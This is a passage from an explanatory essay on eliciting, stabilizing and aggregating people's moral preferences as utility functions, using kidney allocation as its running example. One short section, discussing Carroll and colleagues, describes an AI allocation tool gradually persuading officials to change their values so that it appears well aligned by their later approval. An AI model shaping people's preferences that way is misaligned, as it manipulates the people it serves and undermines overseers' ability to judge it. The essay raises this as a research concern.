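| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
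|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could ask for a coin flip | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The group that had to choose gave the more popular patient 83% of the votes. The usual assumption is that undecided people find the patients equally deserving and, if forced, choose at random. That would split the 275 coin flips evenly and give the more popular patient 77%. If undecided people instead voted like everyone else, the figure would be 89%. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced. They leaned toward one patient but didn't think that patient should be certain to get the kidney.

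McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions with a statistical test. The test treats votes as independent although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. But they describe a pattern they saw throughout their studies. If two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A linear function fitted to the forced choices would always rank the heavier drinker second, even though most people would rather ignore the difference.

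People may want a coin flip for several reasons. They may find the patients too similar to separate, be reluctant to turn down either of two strong candidates, or not want to be responsible for someone's death. McElfresh and colleagues turned such reasons into models. In the simplest, people want a coin flip when the two utilities are close:

$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{u(A)-u(B)} + e^{u(B)-u(A)}}.$$

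The number λ measures how readily the person asks for a coin flip. At λ = 1, someone whose utilities for two patients differ by 0.1 asks for one 57% of the time, compared with 27% if the utilities differ by 2.

To compare the models, the researchers gave 132 people 40 choices each and allowed them to answer with a coin flip. They excluded the 26 people who never chose the coin flip, then fitted every model to half of each remaining person's answers.

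| When the model predicts a coin flip | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The utilities are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 |
| Other models: neural network, standard logit, random answers | 36 |

No single explanation fits everyone, but these counts are a rough guide because the models were fitted to only 20 answers per person. The differences in accuracy were also small: for the median participant, the model based on close utilities gave the actual answers to new questions an average probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard logit model.

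In all five indecision models, the person has a utility function and sometimes declines to act on it. The estimated weights were similar across the models and favored patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. A defender of utility functions can therefore argue that indecision makes the function harder to see but doesn't refute it. The experiments can't confirm this, because the models assume that the function exists.

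Flipping a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney has an expected utility halfway between the utilities of giving it to each, so it can never be better than both. But someone may think the coin flip is the best option because it gives each patient an equal chance. A utility function can represent that view only if it scores how the choice was made as well as who got the kidney. Language models seem to differ from people in that they rarely express indecision, even though *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered them a coin flip too.

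### Rules and thresholds

Someone may hold that saving more lives always comes first and that waiting time only breaks ties. The philosopher James Griffin calls this kind of strict priority trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of the other. Suppose a linear function gives a life a weight of 1,000 and a year of waiting a weight of 1. Then 1,001 more years of waiting, added up over all the patients, outweigh one more life. Raising the weight of a life to a million only increases the number of years needed to outweigh it. No finite weights can reproduce the priority as long as waiting has any weight and its total has no upper limit.

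Real quantities have limits, and large weights can work within them. In one simulation, Freedman and colleagues gave patients scores between 0.993 and 1. Adding up these scores would always favor the larger set of transplants, as long as the smaller set had no more than 141 patients.

This works because lives come in whole numbers. If the first priority can vary by any amount, as expected life years can, no utility function can represent it exactly, even over a short range, because a gain of one minute has to outweigh any difference in waiting. A person with this priority also violates the continuity axiom.

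Keswani and colleagues looked for rules like these when they interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation between January and July 2024. The participants were aged 19 to 53, and 13 were women. They imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules, discussed which facts should matter, and then compared three pairs of patients, explaining their reasoning aloud. The researchers built the first pair from facts the participant had just called relevant. They took the other two from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, where many people had changed their answers. These two pairs again divided people, with 14 of the 20 choosing the first patient in one pair and 12 in the other.

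Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute nonlinearly. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers or two. Several thought waiting time became important only after about five years, having learned that people survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average. Two said dependents count only if they, or the patient, are young. One compared life years first and considered dependents only if the life years were close. Four gave each patient points for favorable facts and compared the totals.

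At the end, the interviewers described five ways of deciding, including following gut feeling, using if-then rules, and giving each fact a weight and adding up the weights. Most participants said the weighted sum was closest to what they did, but they could only say which facts mattered more, not how much more. Some also mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

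Not all of these habits are equally hard to reconcile with a utility function.

| What the participant does | What can represent it |
|---|---|
| Counts dependents as yes or no | An additive function with a step |
| Counts dependents only if they are young | A function in which the two attributes interact |
| Ignores small differences in life years | Possibly no utility function |

Suppose someone ignores differences of two years or less in life gained and then chooses whoever has waited longer. If the difference is larger, they choose the patient who would gain more years. Consider three patients:

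| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| C | 14 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 3 |
| E | 10 | 5 |

This person chooses D over C and E over D because, in each pair, the difference in life years is small and the one chosen has waited longer. But C would gain four more years than E, so they choose C over E. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers can reproduce them.

Each step follows a sensible rule, and one participant reasoned in much this way, ignoring a two-year difference in waiting time and deciding by life years. Three comparisons per person were too few to show whether anyone's choices would form a cycle. People who saw the cycle might also revise the rule, since someone has to get the kidney when all three patients are waiting. A defender of utility functions can reasonably say that the revised view is the one worth eliciting, but people would then arrive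 at the function through reflection, and a survey of quick choices won't reveal it.

### When past allocations matter

A person's judgment about an allocation may also depend on earlier allocations. They may want a group to have priority now because it was passed over before, or want to stop favoring a group once most of its members have received help. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) mentions the staff of Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, who couldn't evacuate all their patients after a storm. Over several days, the staff moved from putting the most vulnerable first to trying to do the most good overall.

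Chen and colleagues studied such shifts with a fictional epidemic and a scarce cure. Officials could give each batch of the cure to one of six overlapping groups: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, people with dependents, people who had followed public health advice, military personnel, or essential workers. The 33 online participants each answered 20 questions and briefly explained each answer. Every question compared two plans for the next three batches and showed how many people in each group would be cured, dead or still at risk under each plan.

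The researchers fitted a utility function with a cap for each group,

$$R = \sum_i w_i \min(x_i, c_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of group *i* that has received the cure, $w_i$ is the group's weight, and $c_i$ is the share at which further cures for the group stop counting. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a cap of 40%, while elderly people have a weight of 2 and a cap of 90%. Caregivers come first until 40% of them have received the cure, and then the elderly do.

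On average, participants gave caregivers the highest priority while few people had received the cure. As more people received it, the elderly and those who had followed health advice became more important, and military personnel fell to last place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical significance. Their formula also limits what they could find, since a positively weighted group can lose priority but never gain it as more of its members receive the cure. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since they matched the priorities in their fitted functions.

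These results are evidence against giving each patient a fixed score, but not against utility functions, since the capped formula is itself a utility function. It scores the state of the whole population, so priorities change as that state changes. But it leaves out some kinds of history. If 40% of caregivers have received the cure, the formula gives the same score whether they went first or had to wait for months while everyone else was served. A person who believes in making up for past neglect would treat those cases differently.

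The standard remedy is to make the history part of the outcome, so that "40% cured after months of neglect" has its own utility. This can also accommodate someone who values a fair coin flip. But if every change of circumstances creates a new outcome, no choices could contradict the utility function, and researchers can't use the answer to one question to predict the answer to the next. Before collecting answers, they therefore have to decide which differences in history can matter, and each difference they add requires more questions.

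### Preferences that people form as they answer

Many psychologists think that people facing unfamiliar choices construct a preference as they answer, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than consulting one they already have. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a classic 1988 demonstration by Amos Tversky and colleagues. When 104 people chose directly between two options, 48% took the first. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two options equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied that they preferred the first. If everyone had been reporting a preference formed earlier, the two methods should have given the same result.

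Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, found a similar gap in medical dilemmas. They asked, for example, how many male patients one project would have to save to be as attractive as another that saves 100 female patients. Between 88% and 95% of participants treated men and women as equally valuable. But when the same people later chose between the two projects they had made equally attractive, over 80% chose the one that saved women.

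Strictly speaking, this is consistent with a utility function, because an indifferent person may choose either way. But if most people break the tie the same way, the tie-break matters, as the kidney exchange simulation showed. Researchers would conclude from the first question that the public is neutral between men and women and from the second that it favors women, and the answers don't show which conclusion is right.

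Keswani and colleagues saw people form preferences during their interviews. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion as they talked. One said a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then used them in a comparison as a sign of quality of life. A view formed in an interview isn't necessarily worse than one the person already held, and it may be better if the interviewer supplied good information and asked for reasons. But it depends on the interview, so two careful interviewers could get different utility functions from the same person.

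*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. This approach treats people as roughly maximizing a utility function, takes maximizing expected utility as the standard of rationality, and holds that AI systems should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as fairness, and that a utility function represents the resulting preferences but omits the reasons for them.

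Losing the reason behind a judgment matters when new facts come to light. Suppose someone gives B the kidney because six years is an unfairly long wait, and it then turns out that B turned down several good kidneys. A person who knows the reason can see that it may no longer apply, but B would still get the same credit under a weight of 0.15 per year waited.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For an AI system that advises on transplants, these standards might cover which facts about patients it may consider and when it must leave the decision to a doctor. AI systems would still learn people's utility functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

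Organ allocation may be such a context, because refusing to make trade-offs doesn't avoid them. Any standard that ranks all the candidates for a kidney consistently settles, at least roughly, how much a year of waiting counts relative to a year of life, even if it never mentions a weight. The proposal therefore still needs numbers, but the weight on waiting time would be a decision that people had negotiated and could defend, with elicited preferences as part of the evidence, rather than a measurement.

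### Predicting choices without describing thought

A linear function can be useful even if nobody thinks in weighted sums. No utility function can represent the preferences of the person who ignores differences of two years or less in life gained. But if patients' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20 years and their waits from 0 to 10, a linear function with weights of 0.10 per life year and 0.04 per year waited agrees with this person on about 95% of random pairs. Most pairs differ by more than two years in life gained, and for those pairs the person and the function nearly always choose the patient who would gain more.

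The function mispredicts the person's choice in about a fifth of the pairs that differ by two years or less, and in fewer than 1% of the others. It also ranks C above D and D above E, so it gets two of the three choices in the circle wrong. A function can therefore be accurate on average and still be systematically wrong about close cases, which are the ones in which people most want advice.

This is enough to justify some uses. An agency could use such a function to discard policies that nearly everyone it surveyed would reject, or to estimate how a group would divide between two very different policies. A researcher could use it to choose the next question. These tasks depend on predicting clear choices, and the agency can check the predictions by showing people new options within the range the survey covered.

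Predictive accuracy doesn't justify presenting the weights as anyone's reasons. If a hospital told the person in the example, "You value a year of waiting at 0.4 life years," the person could correctly reply that they hold no such view. Accuracy within the surveyed range also doesn't justify using the weights far outside it, where someone with a strict priority would start to disagree with them. Keswani and colleagues add that people may not trust a system that reaches their conclusions by a different route. One of their participants worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process."

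More flexible models, such as neural networks, may predict better, but it would be harder for people to check how they work. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining a person's own rules with a linear function for choices the rules don't settle. That would suit someone who rejects some trade-offs outright and accepts others. Researchers would need many more than three comparisons per person to test whether this combination predicts better than the weights alone.

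## When the same person answers differently later

Most of the utility functions described so far come from a single sitting. If the same person would answer differently next week, the weights depend partly on the day the researcher asked.

Response instability means that a person gives different answers to the same question at different times. Model instability means that functions fitted to the person's answers at different times make different predictions. One can occur without the other. A person may waver over one pair of nearly equal options while their weights stay the same from week to week. Their weights may also shift without changing their answers to any of the clear-cut questions.

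A person's answer can change through random error, such as a slip or a near tie that could go either way. It can also change because the person has adopted a simpler way of deciding, perhaps considering one fact about each patient instead of eight, or because they have thought about the matter and changed their mind for a reason. A switch from patient A on Monday to patient B on Thursday looks the same in the data in all three cases.

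### How often answers change

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people changed their answers in several studies with fewer than 50 participants each. On average, people changed their answers to controversial kidney scenarios 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

*Moral Change or Noise?*, from November 2025, reports a much larger study with a similar design. It recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions; only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. In each one, participants made 60 choices between pairs of kidney patients. They saw each patient's child dependents, life years gained, years on the waiting list, drinking, past violent crimes, obesity level, expected working hours and chance of rejecting the kidney.

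Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and swapped the patients' sides so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. In two of the pairs, seven attributes favored one patient and one favored the other. In another two, two attributes favored each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four attributes favored each patient. In one of these last two pairs, the first patient had waited nine years instead of seven, could work longer hours, had no violent crimes instead of two, and was of normal weight rather than underweight. The second would gain 15 years instead of 10, had four dependents instead of two, didn't drink, and was less likely to reject the kidney.

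The researchers calculated how often each person gave their usual answer to a pair. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was lowest for the two lopsided pairs.

An instability of 20% understates how often two answers conflict. If someone chose A eight times and B twice, two of their answers picked at random would conflict 36% of the time. But the participants were clearly more consistent than people tossing a coin for every answer, who would have an average instability of only about 34% over three sessions because chance usually produces more of one answer than the other.

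To measure how hard a pair was for a particular person, the researchers fitted weights to that person's answers to the other pairs and calculated

$$\text{difficulty}(A,B) = -\left|\sum_i w_i\,(A_i - B_i)\right|.$$

Difficulty is the gap between the two patients' utilities with a minus sign in front, so a tie scores 0 and an easy choice scores well below 0. The first two patients in this reference, with utilities of 1.80 and 1.90, have a difficulty of −0.1. Stability was about four percentage points lower for each one-point rise in difficulty. People also gave less stable answers if they took longer to respond or if their choices depended on many attributes.

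*Moral Change or Noise?* treats these associations as evidence that instability is more than random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for that, because random errors are most common when two options are close in value. Inconsistent answers also produce small fitted weights, which make every pair look close. The difficulty score therefore partly reflects the inconsistency it is supposed to explain.

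### When the weights move

For model stability, the researchers fitted a separate function to each session's 60 answers and used every function to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. They then compared two sessions with the formula

$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two functions' predictions match, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would match by chance. If they match on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The formula resembles Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters.

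Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Two utility functions estimated from 60 answers each will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. But this estimation error should be about as large after two days as after eight, so the decline suggests that some people changed how they decide.

The researchers then divided participants at the median of each kind of stability.

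| Group | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important attribute |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex model |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Used many attributes throughout, with little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Used many attributes, and their relative importance kept changing |

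The people in the first two groups simplified their decisions, but it isn't clear why. They may have been tired and saving effort, or practice may have taught them what they cared about. Among those who finished all five sessions, people in these two groups rated more attributes as important than their choices reflected. This is weak evidence that they were saving effort, although their rankings and written explanations did not differ clearly from those of the other groups.

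People in the third group took longer over each pair than people in the fourth, so a researcher who discards everyone with unstable answers will probably lose some who were thinking hard.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the fourth group than in the first. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's pooled answers. Its error rate was only 5 points higher in the fourth group than in the first, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. In the fourth group, networks trained on a single session also did worse over time in three of the four cases tested.

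Part of that gap would remain with any method. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, a function that always predicts the same answer can't be right more often than that. If the other 20% are slips, the function may represent the person's view better than those answers do. But if they reflect a change of mind, the function is out of date.

### Whether people change their minds for reasons

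Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tried to find out how many changes in moral judgment resulted from careful thought. They used six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. They asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should make the sacrifice, and asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, and those that crossed moved by more than three points.

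A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, so the researchers collected a third set of ratings from 241 of the same people a week later. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing again. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection also did little to predict who would change.

Only 16% of participants said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind. Even if every change they made was reasoned, those changes make up less than a fifth of the total. These results make it risky to assume that a later answer is wiser, although people can forget why they changed their minds, and dilemmas about killing differ from choices between patients.

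### Which answer should count

A member of a transplant committee might answer the same survey differently in January and in March. Suppose the weights fitted to the January answers are 0.10 per life year gained and 0.15 per year waited, which makes a year of waiting worth a year and a half of life. If the March weights are 0.20 and 0.05, a year of waiting is worth only three months of life. The committee then has to choose which of four patients gets the next kidney.

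| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited | January utility | March utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 12 | **2.60** | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| G | 15 | 7 | 2.55 | 3.35 | **2.95** |
| H | 18 | 1 | 1.95 | **3.65** | 2.80 |
| J | 12 | 5 | 1.95 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

The earlier answers favor F, the later ones favor H, and the average of the two favors G. The survey left out the fact that J has antibodies against nearly all donors and may never get another offer. When the member hears this and thinks it over, they decide that J should have the kidney, although neither set of answers favored J.

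The case for the January answers is strongest if the member was fresh then and tired by March. Earlier answers also can't have been influenced by a system that didn't yet exist. And people sometimes want their earlier choices to override their later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. Always following the earlier request risks lock-in, where a system keeps enforcing values that the person has since had good reason to give up.

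One reason to use the March answers is that the member may have formed a view only by working through many comparisons. We also normally let people change their minds, and it would be odd to count a committee member's vote after they had withdrawn it. Carroll and colleagues object that training an AI system to earn people's final approval rewards it for changing what they approve of. For instance, an allocation tool might gradually persuade officials that waiting time hardly matters, and it would then look well aligned if we judged it by their later answers.

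Averaging a committee member's answers makes sense if their view never changed and the differences are random error, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew defends a weighted average even when values do change, on the view that a person is a collective of past, present and future selves and a decision should take account of the values of each. This view is appealing for a decision such as whether to adopt a child, because the future self has to live as a parent. It is poorly suited to kidney allocation, because the patients, rather than the committee member's later self, live with the decision.

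Averages have two further problems. They depend on the size of the weights, which partly reflects how consistently someone answered. If the March weights were three times as large, with the same trade-off between life and waiting, the average would favor H instead of G. An average can also express a view the person has never held. Someone who used to put heavy drinkers lower on the list, and now thinks that was prejudice, would be dismayed by a system that kept half the penalty.

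We might also have reason to follow neither answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare an unstable judgment to a disagreement between two equally competent people. The two judgments can't both be correct, and unless something made the person less reliable on one occasion, there is no reason to trust one over the other. We could then look for a preference that we have a separate reason to follow, such as the one the person would have if fully informed. But someone has to decide what that preference is, and the designer's views may end up replacing the person's.

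Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which lets an AI system act only if the result is at least as good as it would be without the system, judged by every preference the person might come to have. If the existing policy would give the kidney to F, the rule would not let the system change that, because the January weights rank F first. The rule protects people against harmful influence, but it can prevent nearly any improvement. They conclude that all eight approaches they compared either encourage undesirable influence or are too risk-averse.

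The right choice between F, G and H depends on why the answers changed. Random error is a reason to average the answers, fatigue is a reason to prefer the earlier ones, and a considered change of mind is a reason to follow the later ones. If the committee doesn't know which of these happened, it has no good basis for choosing and should go back to the member before using the survey to give anyone priority.

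### Asking again and asking why

Repeating the sessions is the simplest remedy and works well against random error. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and each slip is independent, the majority of three answers matches it 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Having more answers from each person also makes it possible to fit individual utility functions. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which gathered kidney choices over two weeks, found that individual models predicted better than models of groups. But many people drop out, as the November 2025 study shows, and repeated answers don't reveal whether a difference comes from fatigue or a change of mind. Giving recent answers more weight helps if people have learned something but does harm if they have stopped paying attention.

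*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone rarely reveal why a person changed, and recommends also collecting people's reasons. A related check is to show people the policy their answers imply and ask whether they accept it. Shah, Chapman and colleagues (2015), in *Do respondents completing abstract, hypothetical priority-setting exercises agree with the policy implications*, did this with choices about which patients a health service should treat. Each of three interpretations of people's answers had majority support, but only 86 of 300 people accepted all three. In focus groups, some participants chose not to treat the very ill, then agreed that the very ill should have priority.

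Such a mismatch doesn't show whether the choice or the principle is wrong. Some respondents objected to vague words in the policy statements, such as "soon" and "very ill". The wording of the choices mattered too. When Shah and colleagues replaced an abstract description with a fuller one, which mentioned that all the patients were 75, the share who favored a longer life extension over helping patients closer to death rose from 59% to 67%. Asking for reasons can reveal a misunderstanding, but it doesn't settle which answer the researcher should keep.

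Deliberation gives people information, time and other people's arguments. *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson, 1999) reports on 60 patients from two English general practices who met in small groups twice, two weeks apart. At first, about half wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but after discussion many of them no longer did. This is directly relevant to the kidney surveys, where respondents gave heavy drinkers lower priority.

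The change may have come from better arguments, or from reluctance to condemn people in front of others. Dolan and colleagues compared the same people before and after, without a control group that skipped the discussions. *Does deliberation make a difference?* used a controlled design and notes that such rigorous tests had been lacking. Deliberation also takes a lot of time. In *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020) describe a forum that brought 24 citizens together for three weekends to discuss eight cases. That may be worthwhile for a national policy, where a few well-considered views could be more useful than hundreds of quick ones.

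Even a considered view can become outdated, so a system used for years needs fresh answers from time to time. The rising error rates in the November 2025 study support this for people whose weights keep changing, though the data cover little more than a week. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tests a procedure for updating an AI system as values change, using simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The researchers wrote those people's values themselves, giving authority and loyalty more weight in the earlier periods. Such a test can show whether software follows a known shift in values, but not whether it can distinguish a considered shift from a passing one.

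Carroll and colleagues point out that asking again doesn't necessarily undo lock-in, because people whose views a system has shaped may endorse those views. Doctors who have followed a tool's rankings for five years might come to see its weights as natural and repeat them in the next survey. An agency could check for this by asking the same questions of doctors who have never used the tool.

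## Combining the utilities of many people

A transplant board has to adopt one allocation policy. When its members want different policies, the board may not know which to choose, even if it has a reliable utility function for each member. Aggregation means combining several people's utility functions or choices into one.

Suppose the board scores three policies from 0 to 1 on life years and on equity between groups of patients. Policy P scores (1, 0), Q scores (0, 1) and R scores (0.6, 0.6). Ana gives life years a weight of 0.9 and equity 0.1, and Ben does the reverse.

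| Policy | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

R has the highest average utility, although neither person ranks it first. It looks like a decent compromise, since each person gives up 0.3 relative to their favorite. But R would still have the highest average if both gave it a utility of only 0.51, which would make it barely better for each of them than a coin toss between P and Q.

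If we triple Ana's utilities, to 2.7, 0.3 and 1.8, her preferences stay the same, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. But the averages become 1.4 for P, 0.6 for Q and 1.2 for R, so P wins. Any multiplier above 5/3 has this effect, and we can't tell from Ana's choices which multiplier is right. This also matters in practice, because averaging the raw weights from a logit model would give more influence to people who answer more consistently.

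### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) distinguishes comparing levels of utility (whether one person is worse off than another) from comparing differences (whether one person would gain more than another). Adding up utilities requires only comparisons of differences, because adding a constant to one person's utility changes every policy's total by the same amount. John Rawls's principle of doing the best for whoever is worst off requires comparisons of levels.

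Many economists reject both kinds of interpersonal comparison because we can't observe other people's minds. Harsanyi replies that we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He treats them as predictions, based on the view that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychology through laws that are the same for everyone. We know little about those laws and will often be wrong, especially about people from other backgrounds, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. Ng also defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using an old proposal to measure happiness in the smallest increments a person can notice.

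These arguments work best for personal preferences. It makes sense to ask whether a kidney would do more for one patient than for another. But Ana and Ben disagree about how to treat other people, and they may gain nothing themselves from P or Q. Knowing which of them would be happier with the result wouldn't tell us whose view of equity should count for more. Deciding how to scale their utilities is more like deciding how many votes to give them.

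### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about what form a combined utility function must take. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The overall ranking, which says which gambles are better for the group, satisfies them too.
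3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

It follows that the overall utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. Mongin (1994) gives the formula as

$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

A coin toss shows why the overall function must be linear in people's utilities. Suppose heads gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and tails does the reverse. Each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both find the toss as good as a certain outcome that gives them 0.5 each. By the Pareto premise, the toss and the certain outcome are equally good overall. The overall ranking also follows expected utility, so the toss must be worth the average of its two results. The equal outcome is therefore worth the midpoint between the two unequal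 ones. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble. Multiplying utilities breaks this rule because the equal outcome has a product of 0.25, while both unequal outcomes have a product of 0.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights $a_i$. In the example, equal weights select R, but weights of 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben select P. Greaves accepts this objection, because each person's utilities come from a separate ranking that includes no comparison with anyone else.

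Another objection, from Amartya Sen, is that utilities measured with gambles may not measure well-being. The person who valued 10 extra years of life at 0.75, on a scale where no extra years is 0 and 20 is 1, might consider 10 years exactly half as good as 20 and simply dislike risk. For two such people, utilities would sum to 1.5 if each got 10 years and to 1 if one got all 20, although total well-being would be the same. The theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism in its original sense of maximizing total well-being. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) traces the objection to the claim that a ranking of gambles yields only ordinal utility, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility.

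Harsanyi dismissed Sen's way of talking as a "camouflage operation" for utilitarianism. Greaves offers Harsanyi a better defense. Before decision theory, "well-being" may have had no meaning precise enough to settle whether 10 years is half as good as 20. If so, Harsanyi was free to define it precisely using gambles. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further.

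Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967 because it rules out the view that a coin flip can be fairer than either result. In Segal's example in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, two people each value getting the same kidney at 1, so the total is 1 whether one of them gets it outright or a coin decides. One reply is that each person may value a half chance of the kidney at more than 0.5, perhaps 0.6, which would bring the total to 1.2. This keeps the sum but gives up the first premise, because these people no longer rank gambles by expected utility.

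Even the Pareto premise has critics. Suppose Ana and Ben both welcome a new rule, Ana because she expects it to add life years at the expense of equity, and Ben because he expects the opposite. At least one of them is wrong about the facts, so their agreement is a poor reason to adopt the rule. Everyone in the heart transplant study saw the same results for each policy, which avoided this problem.

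### Choosing a common scale

Normalization means rescaling each person's utility function to a common standard before combining it with others. One standard makes each person's weights add up to 1, as the heart study did before averaging them. Another scores each person's favorite policy 1 and their least favorite 0. Both select R for Ana and Ben. But suppose Ben's weights were 0.4 for life years and 0.6 for equity.

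| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights add up to 1** | | | |
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | **0.65** | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| **Best policy 1, worst policy 0** | | | |
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.81** |

When weights add to 1, Ben loses because his policies' scores are close together. This method treats his balanced weights as a sign that he cares less, but he may care intensely about both life years and equity. Scoring from best to worst gives Ben and Ana the same range, even if Ben is almost indifferent. It also makes the result depend on which policies are on the list, since adding one that Ana considers terrible would push her other scores closer together.

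No measurement of Ana or Ben would show which standard is correct. Choosing one means deciding how much say each person should have, which is an ethical choice even when it looks like a technical step in the software.

### The same problem in health-state values

Value sets also average many people's utilities, on a scale normalized so that being dead is 0 and full health is 1. In *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, Schneider and van Hout (2019) describe the rationale for this scale as fairness, since a year of full health counts the same for everyone, but argue that it doesn't give people equal influence. People who would trade away many years for better health give answers spread over a wide range, so they have more influence on how health states rank by average utility than people whose answers are all close to 1.

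Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, imagines two friends who value health states on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Rachel thinks the worst health state is twice as far below full health as being dead is, so her utility for it is −1. Ross thinks being dead is twice as far below full health as the worst state is, so his utility for that state is 0.5. Their views mirror each other, yet their average utility is −0.25, which ranks the state below being dead, as Rachel does.

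He proposes counting each person's greatest possible loss as 1. For Rachel, the worst state then has a loss of 1 and being dead has a loss of 0.5, and for Ross these are reversed. Both outcomes have an average loss of 0.75, so the worst state gets the same utility as being dead, which is 0. When he applied this to answers from 1,252 people in Poland, the utility of the worst state rose from −0.42 to −0.25. In a model that allowed for people who would have gone below −1, it rose from −0.45 to −0.11. Treatments that extend life would gain priority over treatments that improve its quality.

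Schneider and van Hout prefer to rescale each person's answers between full health and the worst health state, and to bring in being dead only afterward. Jakubczyk objects that a later version of this method can overrule a unanimous judgment. In his example, Alice and Bob both value a moderate state at 0.1, but she values the worst state at 0.05 and he values it at −1. The method gives the moderate state a value of about −0.03, which is worse than being dead, although Alice and Bob both consider it better. In *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024) go further and challenge the assumption that QALYs require being dead to have a value of zero.

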